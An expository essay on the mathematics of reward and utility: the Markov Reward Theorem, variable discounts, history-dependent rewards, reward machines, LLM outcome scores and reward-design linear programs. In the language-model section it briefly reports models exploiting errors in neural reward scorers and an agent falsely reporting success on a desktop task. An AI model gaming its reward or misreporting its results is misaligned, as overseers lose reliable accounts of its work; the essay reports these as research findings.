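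According to the Markov Reward Theorem of Bowling and colleagues, preferences satisfy the four axioms and temporal indifference if and only if there are a Markov reward $r(t)$ and a discount $\gamma(t)$ with $u(t \cdot h) = r(t) + \gamma(t)\,u(h)$. The discount is the one in the temporal indifference axiom, and the reward is unique up to a positive scale factor. The proof that these conditions imply the formula is short. Take $r(t)$ to be the utility of the history that consists of $t$ alone, and let $B$ be the empty history, so that the indifference above becomes the formula. Bowling and colleagues have also formalised the theorem in Lean 4, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof.

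They give an algorithm that recovers both functions from the preferences. It finds the utility of each transition, once on its own and once repeated, by looking for gambles at which the agent breaks even. Since $u(t \cdot t) = r(t) + \gamma(t)\,r(t)$,

$$r(t) = u(t), \qquad \gamma(t) = \frac{u(t \cdot t)}{u(t)} - 1$$

This takes far fewer measurements than valuing every history, but the algorithm assumes that temporal indifference holds. Testing that condition would require repeating the measurement with other continuations and checking whether the factor stays the same. The formula fails when $u(t) = 0$, so in that case a different continuation is needed even without testing the condition.

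Temporal indifference is between Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh's two main axioms, additivity and memorylessness. Bowling and colleagues prove that it is equivalent to additivity when every factor is 1, and to memorylessness when the factors may take any non-negative value. The second equivalence needs an exception for factors of 0, because the agent is indifferent between all continuations after a transition with that factor. This violates memorylessness unless the agent was already indifferent between them before the transition. The exception matters in practice because tasks with separate episodes use a factor of 0.

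### Where the variable discount came from

In 1959 the economist Gerard Debreu gave similar conditions under which preferences over combinations of several components have an additive utility. If the components are amounts consumed on different dates, the utility is a sum over time. Debreu assumed that any value of one component can occur with any value of another. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh needed stronger axioms because each transition in a trajectory must start where the last one ended.

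Koopmans (1960), in *Stationary Ordinal Utility and Impatience*, studied consumption programmes with an infinite future. One of his postulates, stationarity, resembles memorylessness. It says that if two programmes begin in the same way, changing that shared beginning doesn't affect which of them is better. Koopmans proved that a few such postulates imply impatience, a preference for having satisfactions sooner, at least for broad classes of programmes. Epstein (1983) extended the postulates to gambles. Becker and Boyd, surveying later work, write that the additive form dominated research on economic dynamics because it simplified the mathematics, while the question of its plausibility was "pushed aside".

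*Rethinking the Discount Factor in Reinforcement Learning* (Pitis, 2019) applies this line of work to reinforcement learning and derives a discount that varies with the state and action. The preferences are over "prospects", each made up of a starting state and a policy to follow from there. The main axiom is dynamic consistency, which requires that the agent prefer one plan to another before it acts if and only if it still prefers that plan just after acting. Pitis also assumes that the history before the starting state is irrelevant. The result is the same recursion as in the memorylessness theorem, with expected values where the environment is random.

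An example in the paper shows why a fixed discount factor isn't enough. A traveller walks along a cliff forever, on a high, middle or low path, and can jump down a level but never climb back. Staying on the high path has utility 50, the middle path 0 and the low path 100. Pitis also assigns utilities to four routes that include jumps, and the seven utilities together don't look irrational. But if an MDP with one state per path and a discount factor of 0.9 fits the low path and the four mixed routes, it must give the high path a value of −30 and the middle path −20. Both values are wrong, and they rank the middle path above the high path. Pitis proves that this order comes out wrong for every fixed discount factor below 1, whereas a variable factor fits all seven utilities.

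Epstein and the economist Richard Meyer had concluded that the factor cannot exceed 1, assuming utilities are bounded. If a transition has a factor of 2 and no reward of its own, putting it in front of a history doubles the utility, and repeating this takes the utility past any bound. Pitis objects that the argument relies on sequences that may be impossible. For example, a chess player has no reason to value a game in which White moves a pawn to e4 on every turn. Pitis therefore allows factors above 1 on some transitions, provided that discounting prevails in the long run. Bowling and colleagues assume that no factor exceeds 1.

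### Testing the two promises

In version A of the promise example, the histories PD (promise, then deliver), PN (promise, then do nothing), SD and SN (the same two after silence) have utilities 3, −4, 1 and 0. Try to write them as a sum with a fixed discount factor $\gamma$. Since PD is better than SD,

$$r(P) + \gamma r(D) > r(S) + \gamma r(D)$$

and so $r(P) > r(S)$. But SN is better than PN, which by the same reasoning gives $r(S) > r(P)$. No choice of rewards satisfies both, whatever the discount factor. Letting the rewards depend on the day as well doesn't help, because the terms for the second day would still cancel.

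Version A does satisfy memorylessness. Delivering is better than doing nothing after a promise, by 7, and also after silence, by 1. The past changes how much the delivery matters but never reverses the ranking. A discount that depends on the transition can express this. Let $u(D) = 7$ and $u(N) = 0$. Give silence the reward 0 and the factor 1/7, and a promise the reward −4 and the factor 1:

- PD: $-4 + 1 \times 7 = 3$
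- PN: $-4 + 1 \times 0 = -4$
- SD: $0 + \tfrac{1}{7} \times 7 = 1$
- SN: $0 + \tfrac{1}{7} \times 0 = 0$

All four match. The reward for promising is negative because a promise on its own creates an obligation, and delivery then more than makes up for it. Silence has a low factor because it makes the second day matter less, not because of impatience.

The table of utilities determines only the ratio of the two factors, which is 7. Suppose we also asked the agent about histories containing only the second day, and it valued a delivery at 1 and doing nothing at 0. The factor for silence would then have to be 1 and the factor for a promise 7. These preferences would still be memoryless, and Pitis's recursion could represent them, but they would not satisfy the theorem of Bowling and colleagues, which allows no factor above 1. It seems natural for a promise to make later events matter more, so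 this limit excludes some ordinary preferences.

Version B changes the utility of SD from 1 to −1. Delivering is still better than doing nothing after a promise, but it is worse after silence. In a Markov form, the difference between the two continuations would have to be $\gamma(P)\,(u(D) - u(N)) = 7$ after a promise and $\gamma(S)\,(u(D) - u(N)) = -1$ after silence. One of the discount factors would then have to be negative, which is not allowed. Version B therefore violates memorylessness and every stronger condition in the table. No Markov reward on the original states can represent it, with either a fixed or a variable discount.

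This standard may seem excessive to someone who only wants good behaviour. In both versions the best history is PD, and it is easy to reward an agent for promising and then delivering. More generally, Pitis proves that if preferences satisfy the paper's axioms and have an optimal policy, then for any fixed discount factor below 1 there is a reward that keeps the policy optimal and gives it the right value. The reward for each action is its utility when the agent acts optimally afterwards, minus the discounted utility of the state it leads to.

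Applied to version A without discounting, the method gives rewards of 7 for delivering, 0 for doing nothing, −4 for promising and −6 for silence. PD and SD still total 3 and 1, and PN still totals −4. But SN, which should be 0, drops to −6 and is now worse than a broken promise. Under these rewards, promising is better than silence by 2 whatever happens on the second day. Under the original utilities, an agent whose probability of delivering is below 4/7 does better to stay silent and do nothing. Under the substitute reward, it would still do better to promise. Pitis makes the general point that an agent may never find the optimal policy, and that the substitute reward can reverse the ranking of the policies it does find. There are separate tests for whether rewards can reproduce a chosen ordering of policies in a known environment.

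### Must a rational agent satisfy these conditions?

Version B does not look irrational, and an agent with these preferences never has to change its mind. On the first day it can plan to deliver if it promises and to do nothing if it stays silent, and on the second day it will still approve of the plan. Bowling and colleagues describe this stability as a separate axiom, sequential consistency, which requires that the best way to continue from a possible history stays the best when that history becomes certain. This axiom already follows from independence, one of the four original axioms. Any agent that maximises the expected utility of whole histories is therefore consistent over time, even if it violates memorylessness.

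Other ordinary values besides promise-keeping also depend on the past. One is variety. A diner who had noodles yesterday may want rice today, but noodles if yesterday's meal was rice, even though the restaurant and the diner's appetite are the same in both cases. Each meal's value therefore depends on the others. Economists call this complementarity between dates, and their additive models exclude much of it by assumption. Another is giving people what they deserve. Suppose either Ann or Ben cleans the depot on Monday, and on Tuesday the agent has one bonus to give away. The depot is equally clean either way, but the bonus should go to whoever cleaned it. In both examples, as in version B, a different past reverses the ranking of the agent's next options.

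Pitis cites a 2002 review by Shane Frederick, George Loewenstein and Ted O'Donoghue, who concluded that discounted additive utility "has little empirical support" as a description of what people do. Pitis answers that people regularly violate rationality, so their behaviour doesn't refute a standard for rational choice. This is a fair reply where people make mistakes, but it doesn't apply to the diner or the bonus, because neither involves a mistake.

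A better reply is that the examples leave relevant facts out of the state. In the promise example, the state on the second day omits that the agent owes someone a delivery. If the state includes outstanding promises, yesterday's dinner or who cleaned the depot, the ranking of possible futures no longer depends on anything outside the state. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh suggest enlarging the state this way for goals that fail memorylessness. Pitis gives a method that always works, which treats two histories as the same state if they end in the same original state and the agent ranks all continuations after them identically. Any difference in the past that affects the ranking then becomes a difference between states. However, even an environment with finitely many states may need uncountably many new ones.

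This reply deals with the examples, but it weakens the case for the axiom as a requirement of rationality. Any preference that satisfies the four axioms becomes memoryless if the state can contain the entire history, so memorylessness is a substantive condition only when the states are fixed for another reason, usually because they are enough to predict what the environment will do. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh infer that states sufficient for prediction are also sufficient for evaluation. But a depot's future may be independent of a promise made the day before even though the value of that future depends on the promise. It is safer to treat the conditions as tests of whether a description of the state contains enough information for given preferences.

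### How much of the past a preference needs

If enlarging the state always works, the important question is how large it has to become. *History-Dependent Recursive Preferences in Markov Decision Processes* (Haskell, July 2026) addresses this question for decision problems with a fixed number of periods. The decision-maker chooses how much to consume in each period, and their tastes and attitudes to risk may depend on everything that has happened so far.

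Haskell first gives conditions under which such preferences have a recursive form. They include completeness and transitivity, continuity, dynamic consistency and a preference for more consumption now if future utility stays the same. Another condition is that current consumption doesn't affect how the decision-maker ranks risky prospects of future utility. Together with a technical assumption about the range of available utilities, they yield

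$$U_t(h, f) = W_t\big(h,\, c,\, M_t(h, \tilde{u})\big)$$

Here $h$ is the history so far, $f$ is the plan from now on and $c$ is the consumption it prescribes for the current period. The function $M_t$ reduces the uncertain future utility $\tilde{u}$ to one number, and $W_t$ combines that number with present consumption. The affine-reward formula is the special case in which $M_t$ is an ordinary expected value, $W_t$ adds a reward to a multiple of that value, and neither function depends on the history beyond the current state.

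At this stage both functions may still depend on the entire history. Haskell then merges histories that the decision-maker has no need to tell apart. Two histories become one state if they meet three requirements:

- they end in the same physical state
- every plan has the same utility after both of them
- they continue to meet these requirements whenever the same consumption and the same next state follow both.

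The recursive formula still works on the merged states. Haskell proves that these states are the coarsest possible, meaning that any other summary of the past that supports such a recursion for the same utilities must keep at least the same distinctions. An agent with the preferences of version B therefore has to remember whether it made a promise, because the utilities of delivering and doing nothing swap depending on whether it did.

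The memory can be small even when the whole past matters. In one of Haskell's examples, enjoyment depends on how far consumption $c$ exceeds a habit $z$. After each period, the new habit is a weighted average of the old habit and what the person has just consumed, so $z$ summarises all earlier consumption. Habits can violate memorylessness, as an example with invented numbers shows. The average is an equal one, enjoyment is the square root of $c - z$, and enjoyment is added over two periods without discounting. A level plan is to consume 10 and then 10 again, and a rising plan is to consume 9 and then 11. For someone with no habit, the level plan gives $\sqrt{10} + \sqrt{5} \approx 5.40$ and the rising plan gives $\sqrt{9} + \sqrt{6.5} \approx 5.55$. For someone with a habit of 9, the level plan gives $\sqrt{1} + \sqrt{0.5} \approx 1.71$ and the rising plan gives $\sqrt{0} + \sqrt{2} \approx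 1.41$. The ranking reverses, but an agent that keeps track of $z$ can work it out in either case.

Haskell's theorem does not guarantee that a sum of rewards can represent the preferences. The functions $W_t$ and $M_t$ can represent preferences that no expected sum can match, such as an aversion to risk that grows or shrinks with wealth. When the preferences also satisfy von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms, as in both promise examples, an additive reward can represent them if the state includes enough memory, but that reward still has to be constructed.

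## Building a reward that remembers the past

When rewards can depend on the entire past, a sum of rewards can reproduce any utility function over histories of limited length. The construction from the first section rewards the agent at each step with the change in utility, $r(t;h)=u(h\cdot t)-u(h)$, so the rewards form a telescoping sum, in which the intermediate utilities cancel.

The promise tables give utilities only to complete two-day histories, so the formula also needs a utility for the first day alone. Any number will do, because the sum adds it on day 1 and subtracts it on day 2. One natural choice is to value the first day as if the agent then did nothing, which gives −4 after a promise and 0 after silence. If the empty history has utility 0, the rewards are:

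| Step | Version A | Version B |
|---|---|---|
| Promises on day 1 | −4 | −4 |
| Stays silent on day 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Delivers after a promise | 7 | 7 |
| Does nothing after a promise | 0 | 0 |
| Delivers after silence | 1 | −1 |
| Does nothing after silence | 0 | 0 |

A kept promise totals −4 + 7 = 3 and a broken one totals −4. These and the other two totals all match the required values. No Markov reward on the original states can represent version B, but here it differs from version A in only one entry. The construction also works with a fixed discount factor, since dividing the reward at step $n$ by $\gamma^{n-1}$ cancels the discounting.

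These rewards need only one bit of the history, "promise outstanding", which a promise switches on and a delivery switches off. Delivering earns 7 when the bit is on, and 1 or −1 (depending on the version) when it is off. Once the state includes this bit, every reward depends only on the current state and action, so the reward is Markov again.

### From worlds to histories

In *Utility versus Reward function*, Armstrong proves a similar result for utilities over worlds. The agent never observes the whole world, so Armstrong rewards changes in the world's *expected* utility. Choose any policy $\pi_0$ as a reference, and let $V_0(h)$ be the expected utility of the world, given the history $h$, if the agent follows $\pi_0$ from then on. The reward at step $k$ is

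$$R(h_k)=V_0(h_k)-V_0(h_{k-1})$$

where $h_k$ is the history up to that step.

Suppose the recipient collects the parcel from the locker with probability 2/3 (utility 1) and a thief takes it with probability 1/3 (utility 0). Suppose also that the reference policy is to do nothing more, and that a parcel that never leaves the depot has utility 0. Putting the parcel in the locker then raises the expected utility from 0 to 2/3, so the agent's reward is 2/3. If a message the next day confirms that the recipient has the parcel, the agent gets another 1/3. If the message reports a theft, the agent gets −2/3. The expected reward from reading the message is therefore zero. If no message ever comes, the total stays at 2/3 whether or not there was a theft. The agent can't gain by sending itself a false confirmation, because its history includes the forgery.

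To see why the two agents choose the same policies, suppose the interaction ends after step $m$ and the agent follows some policy $\pi$ from step $k$ onwards. The future rewards telescope, so their expected sum is

$$\mathbb{E}_\pi\big[V_0(h_m)\mid h_k\big]-V_0(h_k)=\mathbb{E}_\pi\big[U\mid h_k\big]-V_0(h_k)$$

where $U$ is the utility of the world. The two sides are equal because no choices remain after step $m$. At that point the reference policy makes no difference, and $V_0(h_m)$ is simply the expected utility of the world given everything the agent has seen. Averaging it over the possible full histories gives the expected utility of following $\pi$. The term $V_0(h_k)$ depends on the past and the reference policy, but not on $\pi$. The policy with the highest expected reward is therefore the one with the highest expected utility.

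This argument requires a known final step. Without one, the reference policy may never drop out, so infinite histories need separate treatment. Armstrong also assumes finitely many actions and observations, and an agent that is Bayesian (it updates its probabilities correctly on the evidence) and logically omniscient (it can work out every consequence of what it knows). The agent's expected utilities are therefore exact.

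A real system would assign some histories the wrong value. An error in the value of an intermediate history would not change which policy is best, because the sum adds that value at one step and subtracts it at the next. Errors in the values of complete histories do not cancel, so an agent that maximises the reward would favour complete histories whose values are too high.

The reverse conversion is easier because the utility of a world is the sum of the rewards in the agent's history in that world. Neither conversion is unique. A different reference policy gives different rewards, and one can add a reward at one step and subtract it later. In the promise example, suppose the reference policy tosses a fair coin on the second day instead of doing nothing. In version A, a promise then has a value of −0.5, so delivering afterwards earns 3.5 and doing nothing earns −3.5. If the starting value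 is 0, the totals are still 3 and −4.

A comment on Armstrong's post describes a case where one world is better than another, but the only way to reach the better world is to kill everyone and replace them with happier people. A reward can penalise the killing when it happens, but a utility function that depends only on the final state cannot. The reply was to let utility depend on the entire history of states. The equivalence therefore doesn't fix a utility function that leaves out something its designer cares about.

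### What the equivalence is worth

Bowling and colleagues point out that the telescoping reward makes the reward hypothesis trivially true for any preference that satisfies von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms, but they don't think this settles the question. The agent generally can't compute such a reward from its latest observation alone, and a bounded agent, or a bounded outside observer who supplies the reward, may be unable to compute it at all.

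The construction doesn't make preferences simpler to specify. In the earlier example with ten possible transitions and six steps, a utility function takes a million numbers, while a reward for each transition after each possible past takes 10 + 100 + … + 1,000,000 = 1,111,110. A learner would also struggle with such a reward, because in a long task it rarely has exactly the same past twice. What it learned about one reward wouldn't help it predict the next unless it could recognise that two pasts were alike.

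The construction also requires its designer to know the utilities already. Armstrong suggests that utility functions are most useful when we know which outcomes are ideal, and reward functions when we know which local moves are best. Using the formula to turn the first kind of knowledge into the second requires calculating how each move changes the expected utility of the entire future, which is most of what a planning agent has to do anyway.

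### Reward machines

The promise bit is a very small reward machine, a kind of finite automaton that Rodrigo Toro Icarte and colleagues introduced in 2018. A reward machine has a fixed list of states. A labelling function detects events, such as "the agent has reached the office". The current state and the latest event determine the reward and the next state.

Corazza, Gavran and Neider (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Reward Machines*, use an example in which an agent moves around a grid looking for ore. It must find equipment first, then mine gold or platinum, then take the ore to market, without falling into a trap. Their machine has five states:

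| Machine state | Event | Reward | Next state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | Finds equipment | 0 | Equipped |
| Equipped | Finds gold | 0 | Has gold |
| Equipped | Finds platinum | 0 | Has platinum |
| Has gold | Reaches market | 1 | End |
| Has platinum | Reaches market | 1.1 | End |
| Any state before the end | Falls into a trap | 0 | End |

Any other event earns nothing and leaves the machine's state unchanged. An agent that arrives at the market might earn 0, 1 or 1.1, and its position on the grid determines which only in combination with the machine state. The machine discards everything else about the past, such as the route the agent took.

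Standard learning algorithms work on these pairs of environment state and machine state, but they waste effort if they treat each pair as a new situation. With a grid of 108 squares, four actions and a five-state machine, such an algorithm has to learn what happens in 108 × 5 × 4 = 2,160 cases. Much of this work is repeated, because going left from a given square has the same effect on the agent's position whether or not it is carrying gold.

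*Model-Based Reinforcement Learning in Discrete-Action Non-Markovian Reward Decision Processes* (Trapasso, Iocchi and Patrizi, 2025) uses this in an algorithm called QR-Max. The algorithm learns the environment once, for 108 × 4 = 432 cases, and separately learns how each of the 540 combinations of square and machine state updates the machine. The machine has no randomness, so one observation of each combination is enough.

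The tests of QR-Max used office-like grids where an agent fetches and delivers items. On a 12-by-9 grid with obstacles, QR-Max needed about 24,000 steps to learn a policy statistically indistinguishable from the best one. R-Max, an older algorithm that works directly on the pairs, needed about 272,000. In a 15-by-15 maze, delivering coffee from a nearby machine was worth 1, and delivering coffee from another machine was worth 1,000. QR-Max learned to use the better machine in about 20,000 steps. QRM, a method that learns without a model of the environment, took almost 10 million, even though it was given the reward machine in advance and QR-Max was not. However, QR-Max observed the reward machine's current state at every step, so it never had to infer which events mattered.

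The number of machine states depends on how much of the past affects the reward. *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards* (2023) includes an example in which the agent gets a reward of 0.5 for playing only if it has not played in the previous $N-1$ steps. A machine for this reward has to count the steps since the agent last played, up to $N-1$, so it needs $N$ states.

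Some preferences depend on more information than any finite machine can store. If a robot may have up to ten promises outstanding and the reward depends on the exact number, eleven states are enough, but if there is no upper limit, no finite machine can keep count. The consumption habit in Haskell's example is a single number, but it can take infinitely many values, so a finite machine can't store it either. Other kinds of memory make it possible to represent some of these preferences. For instance, storing the reward accumulated so far lets a reward function represent aversion to risk.

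### Learning the machine when rewards or sensors are noisy

If nobody can write the machine down, an agent may be able to infer it from the rewards it receives. Early methods searched for a machine that reproduced every observed reward exactly. This fails when rewards vary by chance. In the mining example, the same delivery might earn a reward of 0.95 one day and 1 the next because the price of platinum changed. An exact method then either finds no machine that fits or keeps adding states to explain random fluctuations.

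Corazza and colleagues instead look for the smallest machine whose average rewards are within a known margin of every observation. They prove that the agent's policy becomes optimal in the long run, provided the noise never hides the difference between two rewards with different averages. In their mining experiments, an exact method ran out of time, and their algorithm learned faster than one that replayed each sequence of events 20 times to average out the noise. The method, first presented in 2022, handles noisy rewards but still assumes that the agent detects events correctly.

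*Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments* (Parac, Nodari and colleagues, 2026) drops that assumption. The agent assigns a probability to each machine state. If its task is to fetch coffee and take it to an office, an uncertain sensor reading might leave it 65% confident that it has the coffee. Its reward is the change in the probability it assigns to having succeeded, minus the change in the probability it assigns to having failed. Meanwhile, the agent searches for a machine that explains its more reliable experiences, and replaces the current machine when that machine's predictions are wrong too often.

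With a coffee sensor that was right 80% of the time, this agent completed the task consistently and did as well as one with a perfect handmade machine. A recurrent neural network, which carries a learned memory from step to step, never succeeded consistently, even with perfect sensors. But the method worked less well on longer tasks. When the agent had to visit a series of places in order and every sensor was 80% reliable, performance was high for up to three places, began to fall at four and collapsed at five. Learning the machine requires some successful attempts without sensor errors, and these become exponentially rarer as the task gets longer.

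A language model can write the reward machine instead. In *RM-VLM*, Parac, Ardon and colleagues (2026) asked one to turn instructions such as "Place the cube into the drawer and open the window" into reward machines. In 114 of 120 attempts, its machine was equivalent to an expert's. They also used the same model, which accepts images, to label the events in camera pictures. The reward is the change in the total reward the agent expects to have accumulated, given its uncertainty about the machine state. Like Armstrong's reward, it telescopes, so a belief the agent later corrects leaves no lasting error in the total.

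In one grid task, the agent had to visit six objects, red before blue and blue before green. Agents trained with the machine succeeded 98% of the time. When the image model judged the whole task at once, success was close to zero. These training runs used machines written by experts, so they tested the labelling of events more than the writing of machines. The hardest task for the labeller required a robot to close a drawer and a window and lock both. The robot succeeded 53% of the time with the model's labels and 97% with correct ones.

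A system can also learn the event detector and the machine together. Dewidar and Umili (2025), in *Fully Learnable Neural Reward Machines*, train both from rewards and raw observations, including images. Their system generally outperformed recurrent networks, most clearly on tasks where the agent had to avoid certain objects. However, they gave it the number of event types to look for, which a designer often would not know.

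All these systems record events that somebody can name or a detector can learn to recognise. That works well for events involving coffee and drawers. Detecting whether the agent has made a promise would be much harder, because people can make promises in so many ways.

### Language models and end-of-episode scores

A language model generates text one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. *Baselines and Score Centering in Policy Gradient Estimation* (2026) describes this as a Markov decision process in which the state is the prompt plus all the text so far. Because the state includes the entire history, any reward that depends on the text is Markov without a reward machine. Keeping the entire history is practical here because the model takes the earlier text as input anyway.

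Developers often train such models with a single score for the finished text. In *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the Chinese company DeepSeek describes training a model on mathematics, coding and logic problems. A rule checks whether the final answer to a mathematics problem is correct, and a set of tests checks whether a program works. The reward adds this score for correctness to a score for using the required format. DeepSeek did not use neural networks to score the reasoning tasks, because it had found that models learn to exploit such networks' errors during large-scale training.

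The same practice extends to agents that use tools over many turns. In *Multiscale Policy Optimization for Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026), the agent alternates between its own outputs and feedback from the environment. The last token of the interaction receives the whole reward and every earlier token receives zero, which is the telescoping construction with a utility of zero for every unfinished transcript. The training objective is to maximize the expected score, so the score is a utility function over whole episodes, although the trained model may not pursue that utility as its own goal.

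A single score at the end makes it difficult to tell which steps helped. *ARCA* (2026) starts from a common method that compares each response's score with those of other responses to the same prompt, then applies the result equally to every token in the response. This penalizes a sound step in a failed solution as much as the mistake that ruined it. Armstrong's reward would instead give each token the change in the expected final score. The total would stay the same, up to a constant for each prompt, but someone would have to estimate the expected score at every step.

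A score that depends only on the transcript is a utility function over text, so it gives the same value to any two worlds that produce the same text. *Agentic Reward Modeling* (2026) describes an agent that had to switch on "Do Not Disturb" on an Ubuntu computer. The menu closed as the agent clicked, and the agent's screenshots didn't show whether the setting had changed. The agent reported success, but it had failed. A second agent discovered the failure by examining the computer itself, where a notification was still on the screen.

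Some training environments build such checks into the score. In *Verifier-Grounded Agentic RL for Provably Correct Code* (2026), the environment stores the current program, the results of verification attempts and a set of hidden tests. The model can change this record only through a fixed list of actions, and its written reasoning never affects the reward. Two identical transcripts could therefore receive different scores if the hidden tests differed. A utility function over worlds would also depend on what happens when somebody uses the program.

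## Searching for a reward in a known environment

Reward machines add memory to the state, but a designer may be unable to change the states, or may first want to know whether the change is necessary. Suppose the states, actions and transition probabilities are fixed, and the designer can choose only a Markov reward. The reward must correctly rank the policies available in this environment but, unlike in the earlier tests, need not value every possible history correctly.

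The problem is trivial if the designer only wants one particular deterministic policy to be optimal. A reward of 1 for the action that the policy prescribes in each state, and 0 for every other action, is enough. In *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, Skalse and Abate (2024) prefer a stricter standard that defines a task as an ordering of all policies, because learning algorithms often fail to find the best policy.

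### Three kinds of task

Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, imagine a designer, Alice, who has a task in mind for a learning agent, Bob. Bob maximises expected discounted reward from a fixed starting state. Alice can describe her task in three ways:

- A set of acceptable policies. Each must have a higher value than every policy outside the set. In the strict version, the acceptable policies must also tie for the highest value.
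- An ordering of policies, which may leave some pairs unranked. In a grid with a goal and a fire, Alice could rank reaching the goal above standing still, and standing still above walking into the fire.
- An ordering of trajectories of a fixed length. Alice could ask Bob to reach the goal safely within thirty steps, or at least a subgoal within twenty.

All the policies are deterministic and choose actions based only on the current state. Abel and colleagues prove that each kind of task includes cases that no Markov reward captures.

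### One action for each state

Their main example has two states and two actions, $a$ and $b$. The policy $ab$ takes $a$ in the first state and $b$ in the second. Alice wants Bob to use each action in exactly one state, so $ab$ and $ba$ are acceptable, but $aa$ and $bb$ are not.

Suppose both actions always move Bob to the other state, and the discount factor is 0.9. Bob is in the first state at steps 0, 2, 4 and so on, which gives $1 + 0.81 + 0.6561 + \cdots \approx 5.26$ discounted visits. The second state gets about 4.74. If $r_1$ and $r_2$ are the rewards for actions in the two states, the four policies have the values

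$$\begin{aligned}V(ab) &= 5.26\,r_1(a) + 4.74\,r_2(b)\\ V(ba) &= 5.26\,r_1(b) + 4.74\,r_2(a)\\ V(aa) &= 5.26\,r_1(a) + 4.74\,r_2(a)\\ V(bb) &= 5.26\,r_1(b) + 4.74\,r_2(b)\end{aligned}$$

The first two lines together contain the same four terms as the last two, so $V(ab) + V(ba) = V(aa) + V(bb)$ for every choice of rewards. If $ab$ and $ba$ are both optimal, with value $V^*$, then $V(aa)$ and $V(bb)$ add up to $2V^*$. Neither can exceed $V^*$, so both equal $V^*$, and the unwanted policies $aa$ and $bb$ are optimal too.

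Dropping the requirement of a tie doesn't help, because two numbers can't have the same sum as two smaller ones. Version B of the promise example fails for the same reason, since keeping a promise and staying silent without delivering both rank above the other two histories.

The tie does matter for other tasks. Suppose only $bb$ is unacceptable. If the other three policies tie for the highest value, the equation makes $bb$ tie with them. But if Alice lets their values differ, she can set the reward to 1 for $a$ and 0 for $b$, which gives values of 10 for $aa$, 5.26 for $ab$, 4.74 for $ba$ and 0 for $bb$.

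Abel and colleagues show that changing the discount factor or transition probabilities would not let a reward function express the task of using each action once. The reason, which comes from a step in one of their proofs, is that any policy can be turned into an optimal one by changing the action in one state at a time, without ever lowering the value. If every acceptable policy outranks every unacceptable one, such a path never leaves the acceptable set once it starts there. Any two acceptable policies must therefore be linked by a chain of acceptable policies, each differing from the next in a single state. The policies $ab$ and $ba$ differ in two states, and both policies between them are unacceptable.

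The task "always move in the same direction" also fails this test. On a grid where the state is Bob's position, the acceptable policies are always left, always right, always up and always down. If Bob may start in any square, and always left and always up are both optimal, then left and up are both optimal moves in every square. A policy that zigzags between left and up is then also optimal, even though the task doesn't accept it.

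In an article for Google DeepMind's website, Abel, Precup and colleagues (2021) give the example of a robot that should go all the way around an obstacle in either direction. If both directions are optimal, so is a policy that alternates forever between one step clockwise and one step back. Adding the direction of the last move to the state would solve the problem, because the reward could then penalise turning back.

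Abel and Ho restate the 2021 result as the claim that every finite environment has a set of acceptable policies that no Markov reward captures. That claim is stronger than the original theorem, and an environment with a single state is a counterexample. Each policy in such an environment is one action, so a reward of 1 for acceptable actions and 0 for the others always captures the set.

### Solving for the rewards

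Alice doesn't need to find such an argument for each new task, because an algorithm can search for the reward. It relies on the fact that the value of a policy $\pi$ is a weighted sum of rewards:

$$V^\pi = \sum_{s,a}\rho^\pi(s,a)\,R(s,a), \qquad \rho^\pi(s,a) = p_0 + \gamma\,p_1 + \gamma^2 p_2 + \cdots$$

Here $p_t$ is the probability that the policy takes action $a$ in state $s$ at step $t$, so the weight $\rho^\pi(s,a)$ is the expected discounted number of times this happens. It depends on the environment but not on the reward, so the algorithm can compute it before it knows any rewards. For the strict version of a set of acceptable policies, it proceeds as follows:

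1. List the "fringe", which consists of all unacceptable policies that differ from some acceptable policy in exactly one state.
2. Compute the expected discounted visits for every acceptable policy and every fringe policy.
3. Require all acceptable policies to have the same value.
4. Require the value of every fringe policy to be lower by at least a margin $\epsilon$.
5. Find the rewards that make $\epsilon$ as large as possible.

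The last step is a linear program, an optimisation problem in which the objective and the constraints are linear. The rewards need upper and lower limits, since otherwise multiplying them all by ten would multiply the margin by ten. The algorithm outputs the rewards if the largest margin is positive; otherwise, no Markov reward captures the task. In the two-state example, the fringe consists of $aa$ and $bb$, and the largest possible margin is zero.

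The algorithm only needs to compare the acceptable policies with the fringe. Any unacceptable policy can be improved one state at a time until it is optimal. The constraints guarantee that the optimal policy is acceptable, so this path must pass through the fringe. The original policy is therefore no better than some fringe policy, which is worse than every acceptable one. With four states and three actions, for example, there are 81 policies. If only one is acceptable, the algorithm compares it with 8 others instead of 80.

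The other two kinds of task use similar programs. For an ordering of policies, the program has one constraint for each ranked pair. For trajectories, it replaces the expected visits with the discounted number of times each action occurs. In a 2022 summary of the work, Abel and colleagues suggest treating a failed search as a sign that the state description omits something the task requires.

### How hard the search can get

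The search takes polynomial time, so the work grows no faster than some fixed power of the input size. However, the input includes the task description, which can be very large. With ten states and four actions, there are $4^{10} = 1{,}048{,}576$ deterministic policies, and a complete ordering has to rank all of them.

The result also assumes that rewards can take infinitely many values. Abel and colleagues prove that for orderings of policies, the problem is NP-hard if rewards may take only finitely many values. No polynomial-time algorithm can then solve it unless every problem whose solutions are quick to check is also quick to solve. The proof turns logic puzzles into reward design problems, so that finding the rewards solves the puzzle. When every reward must be 0 or 1, each true-or-false variable in the puzzle becomes a pair of final states, one for "true" and one for "false". Constraints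 on the ranking force exactly one state of each pair to have reward 1. For a clause such as "$x$ or $y$ or $z$", an action that leads to the three "true" states with equal probability must rank above one that earns no reward, so at least one of the three states must have reward 1.

If Alice doesn't know which of several environments Bob will face, she can put the constraints from all of them into one program. This finds a common reward whenever one exists, but there may be none even if each environment has a solution. In a counterexample, described here with invented rooms, Bob starts in a hall and moves at random to the left or right room. Alice wants him to take action $a$ in the left room and $b$ in the right room. In one building, $a$ keeps Bob where he is and $b$ moves him to the other room, so he should end up in the left room. A reward of 1 there and −1 in the right room achieves this.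 In the other building, the effects of $a$ and $b$ are swapped, so the rewards have to be swapped too.

This proof covers only rewards that depend on the state alone. If rewards may also depend on the action, Alice can reward $a$ in the left room and $b$ in the right one, and this reward works in both buildings. Abel and colleagues suspect, but do not prove, that similar conflicts exist for the richer kinds of Markov reward.

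### Two experiments from 2021

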